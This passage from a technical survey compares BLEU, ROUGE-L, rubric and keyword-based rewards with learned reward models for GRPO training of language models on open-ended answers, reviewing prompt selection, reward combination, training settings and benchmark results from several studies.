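A strong model can also write unsuitable references. Gemini's references were on average 4.5 times as long as the responses being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between this length difference and BLEU's agreement with users. They suggest that longer texts contain more unmatched n-grams, which hide the useful differences.

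The brevity penalty offers a more direct explanation. If the reference is 4.5 times as long as a response, the penalty multiplies the response's score by e^(1−4.5), or 0.030. Making the response 20% longer more than doubles this factor, to 0.064. If the reference is only 1.6 times as long, the same extra length raises the factor from 0.55 to 0.72. BLEU therefore behaves more like the length baseline when the reference is very long, because the longer response usually scores higher unless its wording matches the reference much less closely.

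Agreement rose as references were added, up to five. But each reference came from a different source, starting with Gemini and DeepSeek and adding Claude fourth, so the increase partly reflects which sources were added. One reference by Claude or GPT-4o already gave over 72% agreement, which leaves at most about 2 points for the other four to add. Having several references also helps with length, since BLEU's brevity penalty uses the one closest in length to the response. A project that can obtain only one reference per prompt should probably focus on getting a good one of about the right length.

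### Agreement by type of question

To compare subjects, Chang and colleagues used a larger set of 18,219 Arena pairs with Claude's references and had a language model sort the prompts into six groups. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. They attribute the poor results to equivalent expressions that look different. Different answers that look alike probably contribute too, since two solutions can share nearly all their working and differ only in the final number.

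BLEU's tokenizer, which splits text into words before counting, may also have lowered agreement, because it works badly on equations and on languages that don't put spaces between words. A project in Chinese or Japanese should therefore use a suitable tokenizer. It should also run its own test, since the multilingual group had only 278 pairs.

The evidence on advice is less specific because the results combine the set's 824 requests for advice with other questions in a group of nearly 8,000, most of which asked for information. BLEU could agree well with people on factual questions but less well on advice, where good responses may recommend different things.

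### ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a combination with a reward model

With a single Claude reference, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE-L each agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. BERTScore compares embeddings of the words in context, so it can give credit for "reduces" when the reference has "lowers". Recognising synonyms seems to have made little difference on these pairs, perhaps because a long answer contains enough exact matches to show which response is closer to the reference.

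These scores may not be the best use of a reference, even when agreement rates are similar. Li and colleagues trained separate policies with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and PrefBERT, their small learned scorer, and human evaluators preferred the responses of the PrefBERT policy.

Chang and colleagues also averaged BLEU with a reward model's score. Because the two scores use different scales, the researchers first standardised each by subtracting its mean over all the examples and dividing by its standard deviation. With one Claude reference, the average agreed with users more often than either score alone. BLEU and the reward model must therefore make partly different mistakes, so when one score is slightly wrong, a clear difference in the other can outweigh the error.

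### Why agreement does not guarantee good training

The agreement test uses existing responses from chatbots that were not trained to raise this score. Training on the score produces new responses and reinforces whichever ones score highest, including kinds that the test did not cover.

The clearest example is the length baseline, which agreed with users 65.1% of the time, yet accuracy fell when Xin and colleagues rewarded answers in proportion to their length. Plain keyword coverage could also do well on Arena pairs, because chatbots rarely answer a question with a bare list of terms unless they are rewarded for it.

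An agreement rate also does not distinguish random errors from systematic ones, so two scores with the same rate can train very different models. BLEU with five references is wrong on about one pair in four. If those errors are random, they partly cancel over thousands of prompts, and training can still improve the policy. If most of them favour longer answers, the updates add up and the policy learns to write longer answers.

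The comparisons within a GRPO group are probably also harder than the Arena pairs. The rollouts come from one policy, so they usually differ less in quality than responses from two chatbots. Chang and colleagues removed pairs that users called ties, but GRPO gives two equally good rollouts different advantages if their scores differ at all. GRPO also uses the size of the difference, while the agreement test records only which score is higher.

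Chang and colleagues tested whether agreement predicts training results by training Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU as the reward, separately on references from each of five language models. Each source's agreement with users had a correlation of 0.34 with the trained model's average benchmark score. They call this moderately strong, but five pairs of unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least this far from zero more than half the time. One of the five pairs may also mix two models, because the paper lists Llama 3 8B as a source of references in the agreement study but Llama 3.1 8B in the training experiment.

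With Gemini's references, BLEU agreed with users 69.5% of the time, well above the length baseline, but the model trained on them averaged 34.6, barely above its 34.3 before training. Models trained on references from the other four sources averaged between 41.2 and 42.9. Llama's references, from a model with 8 billion parameters, did slightly better than those from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

Length may again be the reason. Gemini's references for the pool of training prompts averaged 670 tokens, and the policy could write at most 512. Against a reference of that average length, lengthening a response from 256 to 512 tokens multiplies the brevity factor by 3.7, so the policy had a strong incentive to write up to the limit. In the agreement test, the responses' lengths were fixed, so this bias could only affect which one ranked higher. After training on Gemini's references, the model's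 score fell from 16.2 to 10.1 on one version of Arena-Hard but rose from 51.8 to 61.8 on WildBench, another set of user requests. Chang and colleagues do not report how long the model's responses became, so this explanation is a guess.

Other comparisons also don't show a close link between agreement with human judgement and training results. The average of BLEU and a reward model had the highest agreement, but training with it gave 43.9, compared with 45.3 for BLEU alone and 44.1 for the reward model alone. The 45.3 came from using the references already in the training dataset, about half of them written by people. Using a set of five references per prompt instead gave 44.2. Nobody measured how well BLEU agrees with users with the dataset's own references, because those references answer different prompts from those in the Arena sample. These differences are small and each result seems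 to come from one training run, so they are weak evidence about which reward is best.

The test is still worth running, because a score that can't outperform word count on existing responses is unlikely to improve once a policy starts to exploit it. The test is more informative if the pairs include rollouts from the policy. People can compare two rollouts from the same group before training, then repeat this after a short trial run, including the highest-scoring rollouts. If agreement between their judgements and the score drops sharply, the policy has probably learned to produce responses that the score overrates.

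### Correct answers unlike the reference

Pairwise votes don't measure how many good answers look different from the reference. This is easier to count in code, where tests can identify a working patch however the programmer wrote it. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) counted working patches that looked different from the reference in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, while developing a way to score patches without running them.

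In their method, a language model explores the project as it was before the fix and writes a rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria. Another model then uses the rubric to score each patch from 0 to 1. They scored 7,291 patches that fifteen systems had written for SWE-bench Verified. On the 400 issues with both working and failing patches, a working patch outscored a failing one 82.6% of the time on average. This figure is the AUROC as a percentage. It is calculated like the agreement rate, with software tests in place of human votes.

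The model that wrote the rubrics was given only the number of changed lines in the human developer's patch. But its training data may have included the patches themselves, in which case the criteria might describe the human solution instead of the task. To check for this, Gerek and colleagues divided the working patches by how closely each resembled the human one.

Line recall and token recall both compare the lines that patches add. Line recall is the share of the human patch's added lines that also appear in the other patch, ignoring spaces, so a line with a renamed variable doesn't match. Token recall replaces variable names, numbers and quoted text with placeholders and then compares runs of three tokens, so a renamed copy still matches. On either measure, a patch counts as different from the human patch if its recall is below 0.5.

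| Measure | Working patches unlike the reference | Unlike patches outscore failing ones | Similar patches outscore failing ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line recall | 62% | 80.0% | 88.4% |
| Token recall | 38% | 76.3% | 87.2% |

Nearly all the patches on which the measures disagreed were renamed or lightly rewritten copies, so 38% is the better estimate of how many working patches contain substantially different code from the human patch. That is high for such small repairs, since the human patch changed a median of seven lines. An overlap reward would tend to underrate these patches, and good answers that differ this much from the reference are probably more common among explanations and advice.

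The rubric scored most of the unlike working patches above failing ones, but it still gave higher scores to working patches that resembled the human developer's. With similarity measured by token recall, similar working patches averaged 0.872, unlike ones 0.777 and failing ones 0.512. The gap between similar and unlike working patches was widest on criteria about which files and functions to change, which suggests that some criteria described the developer's choices. The pattern persisted on the 198 issues that had both kinds of working patch, so easier issues do not explain it. Replacing an overlap score with a rubric may therefore reduce the penalty for a different solution without removing it.

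Software tests can have the same bias. In one issue, the Django web framework crashed when a user entered an extremely large year. Thirteen of the fifteen systems caught the error and returned the text that Django already used for other invalid dates. The human patch returned "0-0-0" instead, and the tests required that exact value, although it did not appear in the issue. All fifteen systems failed the tests. Under the rubric, nine of the thirteen patches received full marks and the human patch scored 0.773.

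The rubric's judge was also inconsistent. Four systems fixed another Django issue with identical one-line patches, but three of the patches scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. Any overlap score would have been the same for all four, because a fixed program computes it.

The study by Gerek and colleagues includes the model that Wei and colleagues trained with a reward for similarity to human patches. Thirteen of the fifteen systems, including this one, had an average line recall between 0.26 and 0.38 on their working patches. The similarity reward therefore did not make the model's successful patches on new issues unusually close to the human ones. The study did not test an overlap score against the software tests, so it does not show how often such a score would rank a failing patch above a working one that looks different from the human patch.

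## Combining the scores and running the training

Training on an overlap score that agrees well with human judgments can still produce a poor model if the prompts are unsuitable or another score in the reward outweighs it. The designer has to choose the data first, then how to combine the scores, then the training settings.

### Choosing the prompts

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the choice of prompts mattered more than the choice of reward. They started from Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,000 training examples, and kept its five sources of general instructions. They dropped examples that were not in English or whose prompt or response had fewer than 10 or more than 512 tokens, then sampled a pool of 50,000. They had the untrained model answer every prompt in the pool, scored each answer against the dataset's response with BLEU, and used the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores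 as the training set.

To test this selection, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on smaller sets of 1,000 prompts. The scores are averages over four benchmarks:

| Training prompts | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 34.3 |
| Easy (high starting BLEU) | 33.4 |
| Medium | 38.8 |
| Random | 40.7 |
| Hard (lowest starting BLEU) | 45.3 |

Scores differed by 11.9 points between training on easy prompts and training on hard ones, but by only 3.7 points among the five rewards that Chang and colleagues compared on the hard prompts. The paper describes an improvement in every case, but the model trained on easy prompts scored slightly below the untrained one. Training on 5,000 hard prompts instead of 1,000 gave a score of 44.6, so the extra data did not help.

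A prompt can get a low BLEU score because the untrained model failed to answer it. In one published example, the model responded to a request for headlines with Python code and some Korean text. Such prompts leave a lot of room for improvement. The easy set may also contain many prompts with short, nearly fixed answers, which would teach the model little about writing long ones. But a prompt also gets a low score if its reference answer is wrong, off topic or much longer than a sensible response, and training on such a prompt does harm.

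Chang and colleagues suggest that prompt difficulty matters less when a reward model provides the reward. Their evidence is that Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.9 when they selected prompts by low BLEU and 45.8 when they selected them by low reward-model score. However, both sets were hard, so this comparison does not show how a reward model would do on easy or random prompts.

### Filtering the references and their checks

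Jiang and colleagues instead screened out faulty checks. They began with 100,000 prompts, removed those whose reference scored below 0.7 on both its own keywords and its own style tests, and randomly drew 10,000 of the rest.

If a reference fails tests that a language model wrote to describe it, the tests probably have a bug, such as a Python function that miscounts paragraphs or a keyword that does not appear in the text. The rule misses most broken style tests because a reference nearly always scores well on its own keywords. Removing prompts where either score is below 0.7 would catch many more. The paper does not report how many prompts the original rule removed.

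No filter of this kind can detect a test that passes everything. For example, a keyword list of "company" and "business" gives full marks to the reference and perhaps to most other texts about companies. A simple way to find such lists is to run each prompt's checks on a few reference answers to other prompts. If these score nearly as well as the prompt's own reference, the checks are too weak to use.

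The two selection methods complement each other, although neither study used both. It makes sense to filter first, because selecting the lowest-scoring prompts would otherwise pick out the broken ones.

Selecting prompts by difficulty requires a reference for every prompt in the pool, which here was ten times the number used for training. Chang and colleagues paid about $352 for four further sets of 50,000 references, including $237 for the set from Claude. Their main experiment had no such cost because Tulu 3 already includes responses. Jiang and colleagues spent an estimated $21 on two extra references per prompt and all the keywords and tests, but only for the 10,000 prompts in their final set.

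### How one score can outweigh another

Suppose four rollouts have overlap scores of 0.10, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.08, and format scores of 1, 0, 1 and 1. Adding the two scores gives rewards of 1.10, 0.14, 1.12 and 1.08, and advantages of about 0.58, −1.73, 0.63 and 0.53. The format score almost entirely determines these advantages, so GRPO strongly discourages the second rollout, which has the best overlap, and encourages the fourth, which has the worst, nearly as much as the first and third.

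Although both scores range from 0 to 1, adding them gives the format score more influence here than the overlap score. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so a score's influence depends on how much it varies within the group. The format score has a standard deviation of 0.433, while the overlap score's is 0.022, about 19 times smaller.

A fixed weight can correct this. Multiplying the format score by 0.05 before adding the scores gives advantages of 0.17, −0.51, 1.52 and −1.18. The rollout with good overlap and the right format now has by far the highest advantage, and the one with the worst overlap gets a negative advantage. The right weight depends on the data, so it helps to score rollouts for a few hundred prompts before training and compare the typical spread of each score within a group.

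Another method is to normalise the scores of each type within the group before combining them. In the example, the overlap scores become −0.45, 1.34, 0.45 and −1.34, and the format scores become 0.58, −1.73, 0.58 and 0.58. Averaging the two scores for each answer gives 0.07, −0.20, 0.51 and −0.38.

*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write texts of several thousand words. The reward has three parts, which score length, writing and format. For the length score, a language model predicts a suitable range for each prompt, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A response within the range scores 1, and a shorter one scores its length divided by the lower limit. The writing score comes from a reward model trained on human preferences. The format score checks the tags around the reasoning and the answer and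 penalises repetition. Each score produces its own advantages, and the final advantage is the plain average of the three.

Wu and colleagues chose this method because a plain average can let the score with the largest scale dominate. This is likely with a learned reward model, whose scores have no natural range. The paper describes each score as normalised to between −1 and 1, but dividing by the standard deviation does not guarantee that range, as the −1.73 above shows. Rescaling the scores to that range first would not change the result, because the subtraction and division that follow would undo it.

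Normalising exaggerates small differences when a score barely varies. If the overlap scores were 0.109, 0.113, 0.111 and 0.107, the differences would be a tenth as large as before, but the normalised values would be the same. A difference of 0.006, perhaps from one synonym, would count as much as a difference of 0.06. Normalising also gives a rare format failure a lot of weight. If one of eight rollouts fails a binary check, its normalised format score is −2.65, while the others get +0.38.

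Adding a small constant to each standard deviation before dividing reduces the problem. With a constant of 0.02, the overlap score keeps about half its influence in the original example and a tenth in the example with tiny differences. A designer can also divide each score by its typical spread over many prompts. This gives the scores comparable influence on average, while a score that barely varies within a group still has little effect there.

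If every rollout gets the same format score, that score contributes nothing, but the average still divides by three, so the update is weaker. The update is also weaker when the scores disagree. In the four-rollout example, the averages have a standard deviation of only 0.34 instead of the usual 1. This may be desirable, because scores that disagree are poor evidence about which rollout is better.

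Wu and colleagues did not compare their method with plain averaging, so the finished model's good results do not show how much the normalisation helped. Jiang and colleagues took the plain average of the content and style scores and did not test other ways of combining them.

### Sums, products, gates and thresholds

The table applies six rules to the same four rollouts. Each number is the rollout's advantage.

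| Rule | Overlap 0.10, format 1 | Overlap 0.14, format 0 | Overlap 0.12, format 1 | Overlap 0.08, format 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Sum with 0.05 × format | 0.17 | −0.51 | 1.52 | −1.18 |
| Normalise, then average | 0.07 | −0.20 | 0.51 | −0.38 |
| Product | 0.55 | −1.65 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Gate: −1 if format fails, otherwise overlap | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
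| Threshold: format counts only if overlap is at least 0.10 | 0.98 | −0.94 | 1.02 | −1.06 |

When the scores are added, a high score can make up for a low one. This suits qualities that are desirable but not essential, such as list formatting in an answer that would also work as a paragraph.

With a binary format score, multiplying the scores gives every malformed response 0, just as a gate would. This suits a requirement without which the response is useless, such as valid JSON for another program to read. A reward of −1 for bad format, which Wei and colleagues used for patches, produces almost the same advantages here as the plain sum, because the penalty is far larger than any difference in overlap. Differences in overlap affect the advantages more once all the rollouts in a group pass the format check.

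Multiplying scores is riskier when they are graded. A response that scores 0.9 for content and 0 for style gets a product of 0, the same as nonsense. Multiplying several scores also shrinks the result quickly. For example, three scores of 0.5 give 0.125.

The threshold works like the conditional format rewards described earlier and has the same weakness, since the advantages of the rollouts with overlaps of 0.10 and 0.08 differ by about two points. A threshold is easier to justify when a test has found that scores below it carry little information, as Wang and colleagues concluded for code similarity below 0.5.

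A reasonable design for open-ended answers gates the reward on the few requirements every response must meet and combines the other scores in a weighted sum, with weights based on the spread of each score.

### A composite of four scores

*EAPO* combines rule-based scores with trained models. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer patients' questions, using one dataset about urology and another covering general medicine. The reward is a weighted sum of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

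$$r = \alpha_1 r_{\text{format}} + \alpha_2 r_{\text{ROUGE-L}} + \alpha_3 r_{\text{reranker}} + \alpha_4 r_{\text{judge}}$$

The format score is 1 if the response contains all the required tags. ROUGE-L compares single characters instead of words, which is convenient because Chinese has no spaces between words. The reranker is a model like those search engines use to sort documents by relevance. It treats the reference answer as the query and the rollout as the document, so it can detect similar meaning in different wording. The LLM judge also has the reference answer, but it grades only the reasoning the policy writes before its advice. Logic counts for 35% of the grade, medical knowledge for 30%, consideration of other diagnoses for 20%, and depth and organisation for 15%.

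The advice itself therefore earns reward only for its format and its similarity to the reference. If the reasoning is sound but the advice names the wrong drug, the judge can still give full marks. The judge in Tanna and Jindal's medical reward scored the clinical accuracy of the response.

The main experiments in *EAPO* keep this reward and change how GRPO uses it, so they do not measure what each of the four scores contributes. They do show that the scores can disagree about which policy is best. Zeng and colleagues trained one policy only on rollouts at or above the group's mean reward, one only on rollouts below it, and one on both, which is ordinary GRPO. These are the results on the general medical questions:

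| Rollouts used | ROUGE-L | Reranker | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the mean | 0.147 | 0.688 | 0.783 |
| Below the mean | 0.194 | 0.792 | 0.544 |
| Both | 0.186 | 0.783 | 0.649 |

The policy that the judge rated highest had the lowest ROUGE-L and reranker scores, and the policy with the highest similarity had the lowest judge rating. Choosing the weights for a composite of such scores means choosing which kind of answer to produce. The result was less extreme on the urology questions, where both the judge and the reranker rated ordinary GRPO best.

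The method that gives the paper its name changes the weight of positive advantages during the run. It depends on the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Low entropy means that the policy writes nearly the same response each time. With H₀ as the entropy at the start and H_t as the entropy at step t, the weight is

$$w^+_t = 0.2 \cdot \frac{H_t}{H_0}$$

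with limits of 0 and 2. The weight of negative advantages stays fixed. If entropy falls to half its starting value, the weight of positive advantages drops from 0.2 to 0.1, and the policy has less reason to repeat what already scores well.

The improvement was small. The average of ROUGE-L and the reranker score, across single responses and the best of eight, was 0.664 with this method, 0.662 with only the below-average rollouts and 0.655 with ordinary GRPO. Zeng and colleagues also report two ROUGE-L values for ordinary GRPO on the same test set, 0.312 and 0.301, which differ by more than the method's lead. ROUGE-L and the reranker score are also both part of the training reward.

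### Group size, learning rate and length limits

| Setting | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per prompt | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Longest prompt, in tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Longest response, in tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The learning rate sets the size of each update. Both studies with general prompts used a lower rate for GRPO than for SFT, by a factor of 5 for Chang and colleagues and 40 for Jiang and colleagues. None of the three studies reports a systematic search over these settings, so the values are starting points and aren't known to be optimal.

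The response limit should leave room for an answer as long as the reference. Chang and colleagues ensured this for their main references by excluding any over 512 tokens, but they did not ensure it for the longer references from Gemini. The additional references that Jiang and colleagues generated averaged 652 tokens, well below their limit of 1,024.

If the policy writes its reasoning before the answer, the reasoning takes up part of the token limit. Chang and colleagues tried this, with a format reward for the tags and BLEU computed only on the final answer. They doubled the limit to 1,024 tokens and halved the batch size to save memory. The average score fell from 45.3 to 38.6. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, reasoning raised the model's rating from 668 to 1,221 on a writing benchmark that compares pairs of responses, but only from 8.04 to 8.12 out of 10 on another benchmark. They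 used a 14,000-token limit, a larger model and a reward model to score the writing, and any of these could explain the different outcome.

Whether to fine-tune before applying GRPO depends on the starting model. Chang and colleagues found Llama-3.1-8B too weak to train with GRPO directly, so they first fine-tuned it on the pool of 50,000 examples. The Qwen models did worse with this preparation than with GRPO alone. A short trial of both options is probably the only way to decide for another model.

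### Groups with equal rewards

A group whose rewards are all equal gives GRPO no learning signal, and this happens more often in smaller groups. If a policy passes a binary check 90% of the time, all the rollouts pass in 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight. Larger groups waste fewer prompts, but the compute needed to generate rollouts grows in proportion to group size.

A graded score rarely produces exact ties between different texts. On open-ended prompts, ties mostly occur when every rollout fails a gate, when BLEU has no smoothing and finds no matching run of four words, or when the policy writes the same response several times. If every rollout fails the gate, the policy may need an easier format or some fine-tuning on correctly formatted examples. Smoothing fixes the BLEU case. Repeated responses suggest that entropy has collapsed, and sampling with more randomness may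 help.

Nearly equal rewards cause more trouble than equal ones, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but it is typically too small to prevent this. A designer can skip groups whose rewards differ by less than the score's usual noise, and can estimate that noise by having a language model paraphrase some responses without changing their content and measuring how much their scores change.

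### Mixing open-ended prompts with mathematics

A single run can use different rewards for different prompts. GRPO compares each rollout only with other rollouts for the same prompt, so it never compares a reward of 0 or 1 for a mathematics answer with a keyword score of 0.4 for an explanation. The two kinds of reward don't need a common scale, as long as each prompt always uses the same kind.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Base with 10,000 prompts per run. The mathematics score is the average accuracy on six benchmarks, and the open-ended score is the average over the same five benchmarks as in their other experiments.

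| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 mathematics | Correct answer | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| 10,000 mathematics | Keywords and style | 51.1 | 25.3 |
| 10,000 open-ended | Keywords and style | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| 5,000 of each | Correct answer for mathematics, keywords and style for the rest | 51.9 | 30.7 |

The mixed run matched the mathematics run on mathematics and came within 0.4 points of the open-ended run on open-ended tasks, with half as many prompts of each kind. Although the mathematics averages were equal, the mixed run scored 3.3 points higher on Minerva Math and 2.7 points lower on OlympiadBench. No run used only 5,000 prompts of one kind, so it is unclear whether the two kinds help each other or whether 5,000 prompts are enough.

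Training only on open-ended prompts produced 64% of the improvement in mathematics that came from rewarding correct answers. Scoring mathematics solutions by keywords and style, without checking the answer, produced 86%. Rewarding format alone has a similar effect, possibly for the same reason. These gains are not evidence that keyword scores can separate right answers from wrong ones.

### What to watch during the run

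The total reward can rise while the answers get worse, so each score needs its own curve. In the runs by Wu and colleagues that required reasoning, the writing score stayed close to zero in the early steps because the policy had not yet learned the tags. It later rose above the score of the run without reasoning. The format curve helps here because it shows whether a low early score comes from missing tags, which is not a failure. If the format score rises while the content score falls, that is a reason to stop. Checks for this should begin within the first few steps, because the small model trained only on format had lost most of its accuracy by step 20.

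The next things to plot are response length and the share of responses that reach the length limit. With the full RLVRR reward, length rose sharply at first, then fell and levelled off. A steady rise, or many responses cut off at the limit, suggests that longer answers are earning more reward regardless of quality.

Entropy and the spread of rewards within groups show whether the policy is still producing varied responses. In the runs by Zeng and colleagues, entropy collapsed under ordinary GRPO and grew uncontrollably when they trained only on below-average rollouts. As entropy falls, the rollouts become more alike, and more of the difference between their rewards is noise.

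These curves all come from the reward program or the policy, so they can't show errors that the program misses. People should regularly repeat the agreement test on new rollouts and compare saved versions of the model on prompts kept out of training. The best version may be one saved well before the end of the run.

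## Results compared with outcome and process reward models

Chang and colleagues (BLEUBERI) and Jiang and colleagues (RLVRR) both compared three ways of training on the same prompts: reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward, reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the reference answers. Both found that a rule-based reward could come close to a reward model or beat it, but their BLEU results differ. On Qwen models, BLEU did better than SFT in BLEUBERI and worse in RLVRR.

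### BLEU and a reward model

Chang and colleagues trained three models on their 5,000 hardest prompts, making one pass through the data with each method. One pass takes 1,250 update steps with GRPO but only about 156 with SFT, so they also ran SFT for 1,250 steps, which is eight or nine passes. The reward model had 8 billion parameters. The scores are averages over four benchmarks, all graded by GPT-4.1-mini.

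| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

On the 7B model, BLEU produced 89% as much improvement as the reward model. The 1.3-point gap comes entirely from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. On the other three benchmarks, the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other. With 1,000 prompts instead of 5,000, BLEU led 45.3 to 44.1. The 3B results favour the reward model more clearly, because it led on all four benchmarks and BLEU produced only 61% as much improvement.

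Selecting prompts by low reward-model score instead of low BLEU made almost no difference to the reward-model run on Qwen2.5-7B, but on Llama it lowered the average from 31.6 to 27.8, below the score before training. Either the choice of prompts affects training with a reward model, or results on Llama vary by several points between runs.

BLEU's advantage over SFT in this study holds only against short SFT runs. Longer runs scored 1.2 points above BLEU on the 7B model and 3.9 above it on the 3B model, where SFT also beat the reward model. On Llama, the extra passes did not help, but one pass of SFT had already beaten BLEU by a point. Chang and colleagues note that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair. Even with the number of steps matched, SFT probably uses less compute, since GRPO has to generate 40,000 responses in those steps and SFT only reads existing ones.

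BLEU, a reward based on a single reference, did not do worst on creative writing, even though good answers differ most there. On the creative tasks in WildBench, the 7B model scored 66.7 with BLEU, 67.2 with the reward model and 60.4 with SFT. On the 3B model, BLEU again came between SFT and the reward model, 3.1 points behind the reward model.

### Factual accuracy and human preference

Chang and colleagues also measured how many of the 7B models' claims were true. They used VeriScore, which has one language model extract the checkable claims from a response and another compare each claim with web search results. If a response makes C claims and the search results support S of them, then

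$$P = \frac{S}{C} \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where K is the median number of claims in responses to that set of questions. A response therefore needs both accurate claims and enough of them.

| Questions | SFT | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (200) | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact (100) | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians (100) | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

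The BLEU model had the highest precision on all three sets. On FreshQA, 63.9% of its claims had support, compared with 56.0% of the reward model's, but the reward model matched it overall by making more claims. The SFT model lost on FreshQA mostly because its answers were short, averaging 87 tokens. The leads on the other two sets are only 2 to 4 points on 100 questions each, so they are suggestive at best.

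VeriScore also does not test whether a response answers the question, so a wrong answer can score well if it contains enough true background. When asked the age of the oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022. The verifier rejected the BLEU model's claim that she was still alive in October 2023, but it rejected only two of the other 18 claims. Many of those 18 were incidental, such as the claim that she had lived through the Second World War.

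Two co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU and reward-model versions of Qwen2.5-7B without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that people find the two models about equally good.

However, "at least as good" counts every tie in BLEU's favour. The two annotators preferred the reward model's answer outright in 39 and 57 pairs, or 96 judgements in total. At least one of them called a tie on 57 pairs, so the BLEU answer won outright in at most 87 judgements. These figures are compatible with equal quality, but if anything, they favour the reward model.

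### Keywords and style against a reward model

Jiang and colleagues compared more methods, using 10,000 prompts for each except the larger SFT run. Their reward model also had 8 billion parameters and ranked first on RewardBench, a test of reward models, in September 2025. The LLM judge was GPT-4o-mini with a checklist for each prompt. RLPR uses the policy's probability of the reference answer as the reward. The scores are averages over the five benchmarks used in their ablations.

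| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| LLM judge | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| SFT, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

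RLVRR beat the reward model by 2.0 to 2.5 points on all three models. It also led by 2.7 and 1.9 points when training started from the instruction-tuned versions of the two Qwen models. Its lead over SFT with ten times the data was smaller, between 0.6 and 1.5 points, although the paper's abstract calls RLVRR "substantially" better.

Training with BLEU as the reward made Llama slightly worse, and training with random rewards lowered its score from 40.9 to 12.7. GRPO reinforces random differences in reward as strongly as real ones, so the score of a model that already works well can fall further.

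On Qwen2.5-7B, RLVRR beat the reward model by 4.6 points on IFEval and 5.6 on FollowBench, which test whether a model follows explicit instructions, but by only 1.4 on Arena-Hard and 0.8 on AlpacaEval 2. Removing the style reward from the 3B run lowered its scores only slightly on IFEval and FollowBench, so practice with format checks is not the obvious explanation for the larger leads there. Perhaps training with keywords led the policy to cover everything the prompt asked for.

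The five-benchmark average gives MT-Bench too little weight, because MT-Bench is scored from 1 to 10 and the other four benchmarks are scored as percentages. A one-point improvement on MT-Bench raises the average by only 0.2. Multiplying the MT-Bench scores by ten does not change the order of the methods on Qwen2.5-7B, with RLVRR at 54.8 and the reward model at 52.1.

The judge's possible bias towards the style of the GPT-4o-mini references could also affect this comparison, because RLVRR and SFT learn from those references and the reward model does not use them. This bias does not affect the 4.6-point lead on IFEval, because a program scores that benchmark. But no run gave a learned scorer the references, so the comparison does not show how much of the lead comes from the rules and how much from the references.

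Training on open-ended answers can also affect other abilities. Across four tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 74.9 before training, 78.2 after RLVRR and 77.1 after training with the reward model. SFT on 10,000 examples gave 77.5, but SFT on 100,000 gave only 75.7, mainly because knowledge scores fell. When Jiang and colleagues trained the 3B model on half mathematics and half open-ended prompts, using the reward model instead of RLVRR lowered the mathematics average from 51.9 to 50.4 and the open-ended average from 30.7 to 28.2.

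The RLVRR paper compares each model's responses with the references to explain why RLVRR did better than SFT on the same prompts. The SFT model's wording was closer to the references on prompts from the training set, but not on unseen prompts, where its similarity in meaning was 0.76, compared with 0.78 for RLVRR. The paper describes this as SFT memorising the answers. In another test, a fresh copy of the 3B model fine-tuned on 10,000 responses from the RLVRR model scored 29.2, while a copy fine-tuned on the reference answers scored 26.7, so the model learned more from text close to its own way of writing.

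Responses were about as varied after training with RLVRR as after training with a reward model. Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's responses to the same prompt overlap, was 24.0 for RLVRR and 23.9 for the reward model, where lower values mean more variety.

### Why the studies disagree about BLEU

Both studies tested their models on the first version of Arena-Hard, with the same judge and the same opposing model, GPT-4-0314. These are the win rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

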